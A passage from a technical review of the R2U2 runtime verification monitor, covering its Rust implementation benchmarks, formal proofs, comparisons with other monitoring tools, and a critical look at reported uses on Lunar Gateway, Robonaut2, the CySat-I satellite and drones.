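Aurandt and colleagues compared the Rust monitor with the C monitor of Version 3.0 on four sets of formulas, using traces of one million steps on a 2.8 GHz Intel i7 processor. Two sets came from real projects, the CySat-I satellite and a sounding rocket. The researchers wrote the other two by hand, one with future-time and one with past-time formulas. The Rust monitor reduced the 95th-percentile step time by a factor of 1.5 to 10.5, depending on the set. It also reduced queue memory by a factor of 1.5 to 3 and instruction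 memory by a factor of 2 to 2.7. The researchers attribute the speed-up mostly to the smaller number of instructions. Because the two monitors differ in both language and algorithms, the comparison does not show that Rust is faster than C.

They also ran the Rust monitor without an operating system on an STM32F3DISCOVERY, a microcontroller board with a 48 MHz clock and 48 KB of working memory:

| Formulas | Number | Average clock cycles | Average time |
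|---|---|---|---|
| CySat-I | 22 | 257,836 | 5.371 ms |
| Sounding rocket | 16 | 117,827 | 2.454 ms |
| Future-time, handwritten | 35 | 266,507 | 5.552 ms |
| Past-time, handwritten | 35 | 384,825 | 8.017 ms |

The paper describes this as real-time performance, which is true for many uses. At 100 steps a second, each step lasts 10 milliseconds, so all four sets would fit on average, but the past-time set would leave only a fifth of the processor's time for anything else. A hard deadline also depends on the slowest step, not the average. The CySat-I figure is about 11,700 cycles per specification, so anyone using the Configuration Explorer's estimates for a chip like this should replace its default of 10 cycles for an "and" with measured values.

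### Proofs, code checks and tests

Several kinds of evidence support the Rust monitor's correctness. Aurandt and colleagues proved on paper that the queue's read and write operations are correct and that every directly encoded operator writes "true" for a step exactly when the formula holds there. The group proved the sizing rule separately in its 2023 work on predictive monitoring.

Handwritten proofs can contain mistakes. In the printed algorithm for writing to a queue, a comment correctly describes checking whether the new verdict equals the previous one, but the line below it compares the previous verdict with the old contents of the slot at the write position. The mistake may exist only in print, but it is in the same operation that had gone wrong before. The authors hope eventually to formalize R2U2 in a proof assistant such as Isabelle/HOL, which would catch such mismatches.

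To connect the proofs to the code, they used Verus, a tool that checks Rust functions against conditions that must hold before and after each call. They had also tried Creusot and Prusti, which are similar, but could not directly express the conditions for temporal operators in them. The finished code contains 487 lines of such conditions and covers 25 temporal and Booleanizer operators.

Verus also found places where integer arithmetic could overflow. By default, a Rust program compiled for release lets an overflowing result wrap around. With 32-bit signed integers, two readings of 2 billion would add up to about −295 million, and a check that the sum stays below a limit would pass. The monitor now limits the result to the largest or smallest value the type can hold and sets a flag that the rest of the system can read.

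Verus could not handle floating-point numbers, some kinds of references, or the modulo operation, which the queue algorithms use to return from the last slot to the first. The checks also do not cover the C2PO compiler, so if it rewrote a formula incorrectly, even a correct monitor would evaluate the wrong formula. The authors covered part of what Verus could not check by exhaustively testing the MLTL operators with a method from Kempa's 2024 doctoral thesis. They still want automatic tests that compare a wider range of future-time and past-time formulas with an independent reference.

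### Monitors compiled for one specification

R2U2 is an interpreter, whereas some other tools generate a new program for each specification and verify that program. NASA's Copilot generates C code, and its companion CopilotVerifier proves that the C monitor behaves the same way as the specification. *Verified Rust Monitors for Lola Specifications* (Finkbeiner, Oswald and colleagues, 2020) describes how to generate Rust code from specifications in Lola, the predecessor of RTLola, together with the conditions a verifier needs to check that code.

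This approach gives an assurance that R2U2 lacks, because it proves that the code that will fly meets its specification. In every benchmark that Finkbeiner and colleagues tried, their compiler either produced a verified monitor or revealed an error in the specification. But verification takes a lot of computation, and its running time varied greatly even between runs on the same monitor and specification.

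Aurandt and colleagues reply that such tools have to repeat the verification for every newly compiled monitor, whereas R2U2's code stays the same when its formulas change. They concede, citing the Lola work, that an interpreter is harder to verify. The choice depends on how often the specifications will change. If they are final before launch, a single verified program offers stronger proof of correctness. If operators expect to send new formulas to a spacecraft, R2U2 lets them do so without replacing flight code, but they have to trust an unverified compiler each time.

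VeriMon and Vydra have still stronger proofs. Their developers verified the monitoring algorithms in Isabelle/HOL, which generated executable OCaml code. R2U2's developers object that flight systems seldom run OCaml and that generated code may lack optimizations a programmer would make.

### A monitor on the processor's own chip

Hebballi, Poptani and colleagues (2026) question the use of FPGAs in *Dynamically Reprogrammable Runtime Monitors for Bounded-time MTL*. They argue that a circuit on an FPGA is slower, larger and more power-hungry than the same circuit built from standard cells, the ready-made logic gates of ordinary chips. Reconfiguring the FPGA can mean rewriting hundreds of thousands of lookup tables, and its connection to the processor is too narrow for a monitor to observe every instruction.

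Their alternative is a fixed circuit on the same chip as the processor. It consists of identical units that each perform one of five simple operations, and users program the units and the connections between them after manufacture. A version for 16 inputs, 16 operators and time bounds of up to 256 steps would occupy 0.55 square millimetres and process 1.25 billion events a second. These figures come from circuit synthesis and simulation, not from a manufactured chip.

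The objection about reconfiguration hardly applies to R2U2, whose FPGA version loads new formulas as data without changing the circuit. The objections about speed and bandwidth apply to checking every processor instruction, but R2U2 usually monitors sensor readings and messages, which arrive far more slowly. A standard-cell monitor also has to be part of the chip from the start, whereas R2U2 could use spare space on an FPGA that was already in Robonaut2. The limit of 256 steps would rule out a 40-second deadline at 100 steps a second. The circuit of Hebballi and colleagues releases each verdict after a fixed delay, while R2U2 can report a failure of `G[0,5] q` as soon as q turns false.

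### Bit vectors and predicted inputs

Iowa State's researchers are also looking for faster ways to evaluate formulas. At FMCAD in 2025, Johannsen and colleagues presented a bit-vector encoding that lets a 64-bit processor combine two rows of truth values with a single "and" operation. A queue-based monitor, by contrast, handles one verdict, or one run of equal verdicts, at a time.

Whatever the encoding, a monitor cannot confirm `G[0,40] p` until 40 steps have passed, but a controller may have to choose an evasive manoeuvre after 10. Model-predictive runtime verification, which Zhang, Aurandt and colleagues presented in 2023, uses a model of the system to forecast inputs that won't arrive before a verdict is due. Aurandt and colleagues extended it in 2024 to cases with several plausible futures, such as a nearby car that may either turn or stop. Kempa and colleagues had already found that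 this kind of monitoring needs the shared connection queues. Even if the monitor evaluates the formula perfectly, its verdict can be wrong if the model's forecasts are wrong.

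## Where R2U2 has been used and what the public record shows

NASA gave Rozier an early-career grant in 2016 to develop R2U2 for autonomous space systems. Her project summary, *Multi-Platform, Multi-Architecture Runtime Verification of Autonomous Space Systems*, mentioned rovers, small satellites and drones flying on other planets. R2U2 now has more than a dozen reported uses, but they range from tests on real hardware to a few emails. An asterisk marks work that predates Version 3.0.

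| Platform | Year | What R2U2 monitored | Specifications | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Gateway's Vehicle System Manager | from 2021 | Spacecraft management software | – | "Preliminary results" | Use on the ground |
| Robonaut2* | 2020 | Position sensors in the knee | 12 | Caught the recorded fault without false positives | Recordings replayed on real hardware |
| CySat-I* | 2022 | Satellite power system | 22 | Recovery from eight injected faults | Real hardware on the ground |
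| Taxiing aircraft* | 2022 | Neural network and its camera | – | Monitor design, no detection rates | Simulation |
| CubeSat radio* | 2021 | Communications system | – | – | Simulation |
| Nova Somnium rocket* | 2021 | Control system | – | – | Statement only |
| Drone traffic system* | 2020 | Flight plans | – | Found a timing fault | Statement only |
| High-altitude balloon* | 2022 | Telemetry | – | – | Statement only |
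| OpenUAS* | 2021 | Open-source drone | – | – | Statement only |
| JAXA satellite* | 2020 | – | – | – | Correspondence |
| NASA S1000* | 2015–2017 | Drone with the Autonomy Operating System | – | Flew | Statement only |
| NASA Swift* | 2013–2015 | Sensors and software | – | – | Statement only |
| NASA DragonEye* | 2015 | Security threats | – | – | Statement only |

"Statement only" means that the developers' overviews mention the use without describing a test. Among these entries, only the S1000 entry explicitly reports a flight. When the group presented Version 3.0, it wrote that R2U2 had recently launched on several air and space missions but did not name them. Nearly all the cases predate Version 3.0, so they are evidence more for its algorithms and predecessors than for the new language and compiler.

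### Lunar Gateway

NASA planned Gateway as a small space station in orbit around the Moon, with no crew aboard for long periods. Its Vehicle System Manager (VSM) software would coordinate the station's modules and supervise them as a human operator would. The NASA abstract *Gateway Autonomy for Enabling Deep Space Exploration* cites long communication outages, when nobody on Earth could intervene, as one reason for this autonomy.

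Such software is hard to test on the ground. Companies and international partners build the modules, each with its own manager. Dabney, Rajagopal and Badger explain in *Adding a Verification View for Autonomous Real-Time Architecture* that the VSM team could test only with simplified versions of these managers until late in development, so unexpected behaviour might appear when the real ones were combined.

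The team used assume-guarantee contracts to reduce this risk. It derived them from the VSM's main use cases and broke them down into contracts for individual components. Engineers could check these against models during design, while the builders of each module checked that it met its contract. The team also wanted checks to continue in space, to detect when the software violated a requirement or was heading towards violating one.

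Kempa, Johannsen and Rozier write in *Improving Usability and Trust in Real-Time Verification* that NASA's team chose R2U2 after an extensive survey of the available verification tools. The team wanted a monitor independent of the flight software, so a language with built-in contracts, such as SPARK, did not suit it. R2U2 had already run on safety-critical systems without disturbing them, and its design could pass flight certification. Its open-source C code also worked with NASA's core Flight System, a reusable framework for spacecraft software. This account comes from R2U2's developers and omits how the rival tools scored.

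Dabney and colleagues compare three ways for a monitor to get its data. A monitor built into the flight software can read every internal variable, but it may disturb the program it monitors. Reading the shared software bus keeps the monitor separate from the flight software but adds some load to the bus. They consider software built on the core Flight System a good candidate for this approach. Listening to the hardware buses is the least disruptive.

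In *Trustworthy Autonomy for Gateway Vehicle System Manager*, Dabney, Badger and Rajagopal (2023) describe a component of the VSM that passes telemetry to R2U2, receives the verdicts and responds to them. Each contract's assumption is a logical condition without time limits, and its guarantee is an MLTL formula. Kempa and colleagues give the example of a shared resource that exactly one of three tasks must be using whenever the resource is active. The new notation expresses this in a single contract, while the old one needed a separate formula for each of the three possible outcomes.

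NASA's standards also changed how the group tested R2U2, because unit tests for VSM flight software must exercise every line and every branch. By June 2022 the C monitor had 66 unit tests, which covered 98.1% of its 577 executable lines but only 52.3% of its 2,276 branches. Kempa and colleagues attribute the low branch coverage to a macro for debugging messages that creates unreachable branches and is absent from flight builds. They also compared R2U2's output with that of a slower, simpler Python program on more than 2,000 combinations of formulas and inputs.

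In 2023 the group wrote that R2U2 was "currently operating" in the VSM's core Flight System environment. Gateway had not launched, so R2U2 must have been running with the VSM software on the ground. Dabney and colleagues describe testing that moves from desktop simulations to an emulator called Gateway in a Box, and then to the target hardware. The public accounts do not show which stage R2U2 had reached. In 2022 the VSM team was still writing specifications, and the 2023 paper reports encouraging preliminary results.

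Gateway is now on hold. NASA announced on March 24, 2026 that it intended to pause the station "in its current form" and concentrate on a base on the lunar surface. Its administrator, Jared Isaacman, avoided calling Gateway cancelled and said that NASA could return to it, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Rolls Out New Moon Plan* (2026). In June, a memo from NASA's inspector general, *NASA's Management of Programs and Projects after Mission Termination* (2026), listed Gateway's habitation module, HALO, among four systems that NASA planned to cancel or repurpose.

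Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Northrop Grumman repurpose Gateway elements for Moon Base demo missions* (2026) reports that NASA ordered work on HALO to stop in April. By then the builders were dealing with corrosion throughout the module's main structure. The inspector general's office estimated that Gateway would not have been operational before 2032 even if work had continued. NASA and Northrop Grumman now plan to use HALO's technology in three demonstration missions on the lunar surface, which will test autonomy among other technologies. However, the VSM was designed to coordinate a station that NASA is no longer building.

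### Robonaut2

Robonaut2 is a humanoid robot that NASA sent to the International Space Station. Each leg joint contains a spring, and the robot measures how far the spring twists so it can limit the force it applies near astronauts. Sometimes one of a joint's two absolute position sensors starts up with an error of about 2.1 radians (120 degrees). The control software cannot distinguish this error from a dangerous force on the leg, so the robot freezes until ground controllers in Houston find the cause.

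R2U2 had to identify which of the two sensors, if either, was wrong. NASA's team wanted the monitor on the FPGA that already controlled the knee. All the joint's sensor data passed through this chip, so the monitor needed few extra messages on the robot's bus, and the certified code on the neighbouring microcontroller could stay unchanged.

Space on the chip was tight even after the group redesigned the queues. Installing R2U2 raised the share of lookup tables in use from 51.2% to 79.81% and the number of memory blocks in use from two to 27 out of 32.

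The first specification used a vote among three sensors. If the two position sensors differed by more than one radian, R2U2 would flag as faulty the one that disagreed with the encoder, a third sensor that counts the motor's rotation. The specification required the disagreement to last several steps, to avoid false alarms.

Then a Robonaut2 on Earth developed the real fault, and Kempa and colleagues replayed the recording. A position sensor jumped after 43 seconds, as expected, but the encoder also jumped, to an impossible 998 radians, so it could not settle the vote. The engineers had assumed, without writing it down, that the encoder would freeze during a fault.

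The revised specification treats the jump itself as the sign of a fault. It divides each position sensor's range into six regions about one radian wide, roughly half the size of the faulty jump. If the encoder goes out of range and one position sensor leaves its region at the same moment, that sensor is at fault. For the first sensor and a region n, the pattern is:

`(in_region_n && !encoder_bad) && G[1,2] (!in_region_n && encoder_bad)`

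With six regions and two sensors, this takes 12 formulas. The number of instructions rose from 17 in the first version to 154, or 100 with shared subexpressions. The published table of formulas needs correcting before reuse. Its regions cover only the range from −π to 0, in strips of half a radian, and the formulas for the second sensor check the first sensor's position after the jump. These may be misprints, since the text describes the regions correctly.

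The group then replayed recordings of the fault through the real hardware. R2U2 caught it and gave no false positives during normal operation. A video also shows R2U2 running live on the robot and switching specifications without stopping the machine. This is good evidence that the monitor fits on the chip and can recognize this fault.

There is less evidence on false positives. The two recordings plotted in the paper last about 65 and 40 seconds, far too short to estimate how often false alarms would occur over months of work. The group had also rewritten the formulas after seeing the fault, and it does not describe testing them on separate, held-out faults. The tests ran on hardware on loan from NASA, and the paper treats use in flight as a future step.

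### CySat-I

Students at Iowa State designed CySat-I, a CubeSat (a small satellite built from standard units). In *Runtime Verification Triggers Real-time, Autonomous Fault Recovery on the CySat-I*, Aurandt, Jones and Rozier put the failure rate of CubeSats at about 25% and attribute roughly a third of the failures to the electrical power system. They therefore used R2U2 to monitor that system, with 22 specifications drawn from the manufacturer's manual and the mission plan.

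R2U2 runs on the satellite's onboard computer, which has 2 MB of program memory. Every five seconds, a task collects the status of the power system and passes it to the monitor. If a verdict is false, the computer starts a recovery action the engineers chose in advance. For example, when the number of communication errors between the computer and the power system rises, the computer resets the connection.

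CySat-I was to launch from the International Space Station, whose rules allow only the power system and the onboard computer to be on for the first 30 minutes. Each time step is five seconds, so the team wrote this rule as `G[0,360]` followed by a list of everything that must be off.

The team could not load this formula into R2U2 unchanged because the monitor evaluates every formula again at each step. At step 100, `G[0,360]` covers steps 100 to 460, but the satellite may switch on its radio after step 360, so a correct monitor would report a violation during a normal mission. The team loaded only the condition inside the operator and had the onboard computer ignore the verdicts after 30 minutes. This works, but ordinary flight code now enforces the time limit, and the proofs about R2U2 do not cover that code.

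Aurandt and colleagues tested the setup in mock launches on Earth, using the satellite's real electronics without its solar panels and outer structure. They used the manufacturer's software to switch power lines and subsystems on or off at the wrong time. The satellite recovered from all eight kinds of injected fault. The four faults plotted in the paper each violated a different specification. If the other four each violated a further one, the tests covered recovery for eight of the 22 specifications.

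During the mock launches, R2U2's verdicts also pointed to a possible error that nobody had injected. It was in the manufacturer's firmware for counting how often the power system's voltage falls too low. One specification gives a false verdict whenever this count changes. The manufacturer began a closer investigation. Aurandt and colleagues call it a "potential" error, so it should not count as a confirmed bug.

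The 2022 paper gives a planned launch date of October that year, and all of its results come from ground tests. These show that detection and recovery worked together on the real computer when a test program supplied the faults, but they cannot show how the system handles faults that occur in orbit.

### An aircraft steered by a neural network

Researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center, Boeing and the contractor KBR/Wyle used R2U2 in a 2022 case study of automatic taxiing. A neural network estimated the aircraft's heading and its distance from the runway's centre line from camera images, and a simple controller then steered. The whole study ran in the X-Plane flight simulator.

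In *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, He, Schumann and Yu first used a statistical tool called SYSAI to find where the network fails. When they allowed the aircraft to stray up to 40 feet from the centre line, about half of the simulated runs succeeded. Performance was satisfactory only between about 9 a.m. and 1 p.m. The developers had trained the network on bright images, and by 3 p.m. the aircraft's own shadow appeared in the picture.

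The researchers also simulated dirt on the camera lens. Dirt in many places did little harm, but a spot near the horizon or close to the front wheel could make the network fail. Their monitor locates the dirt and calculates the risk from a map of these sensitive areas. Temporal formulas then filter out brief disturbances, and if the risk persists, the verdict can trigger a switch from the network to a simpler backup. Without the map, the monitor might turn off a working network because of a harmless speck.

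One of the formulas in the paper does not match its description. It should raise an alarm when a heading error of more than 10 degrees lasts longer than 10 seconds:

`G ((|heading_error| > 10) U[0,9] (|heading_error| <= 8))`

If the heading error is 9 degrees, it is neither above 10 nor at most 8, so the "until" fails at once. An aircraft that reduces its heading error from 12 degrees to 7 will set off the alarm if the monitor takes a reading when the error is above 8 but not above 10. The intended rule is `G (|heading_error| > 10 -> F[0,9] |heading_error| <= 8)`.

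The paper gives figures for the network's failures but none for R2U2's performance, such as its rate of detected faults or false alarms. It is therefore best read as a worked design for combining the two tools. The study used an R2U2 design from before Version 3.0.

### The rocket, the drones and JAXA's satellite

Nova Somnium is a sounding rocket from Iowa State, a type that makes a short flight to take measurements. Aurandt and colleagues list it in their 2025 Playground paper among the systems with R2U2 on board, and say that R2U2 successfully checked these systems' requirements "during deployment". The same list includes Gateway's VSM, which has never left the ground, so "deployment" does not necessarily mean flight. The Rust benchmark with sounding-rocket formulas did not run on a rocket, so it does not show whether R2U2 flew on Nova Somnium either.

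The evidence is weaker still for JAXA, Japan's space agency. In 2023 the group wrote that JAXA was running R2U2 on an autonomous satellite mission from 2021, which required proof that the monitor would stay within 200 KB of memory. The only reference for this is a series of emails and a video call from November and December 2020, in which JAXA asked technical questions about embedding R2U2. These exchanges show serious interest and a concrete memory limit, but they took place before the mission, so they cannot show that R2U2 ran on it.

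The group reports a specific result for the drone traffic system, which manages the flights of many drones. R2U2 ran on the system and found a timing fault in a flight plan. The group also says R2U2 has verified the open-source drone OpenUAS and a high-altitude balloon. The paper it cites for the balloon concerns patterns in aerospace telemetry, which a monitor can check during or after a flight. Another study, of a CubeSat's communications, used a simulated system.

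R2U2 was used on NASA aircraft early in its history. On the Swift drone, it monitored the health of sensors and software, and on the smaller DragonEye, it looked for signs of security attacks. It also flew on the S1000, an eight-rotor drone, as part of NASA's Autonomy Operating System. These uses predate the 2020 queue redesign, so they provide little evidence about the current monitors' memory use or speed.

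The short public record after Version 3.0 includes NASA's work on Troupe. Collins Aerospace's access to the Playground does not count as use on an aircraft.
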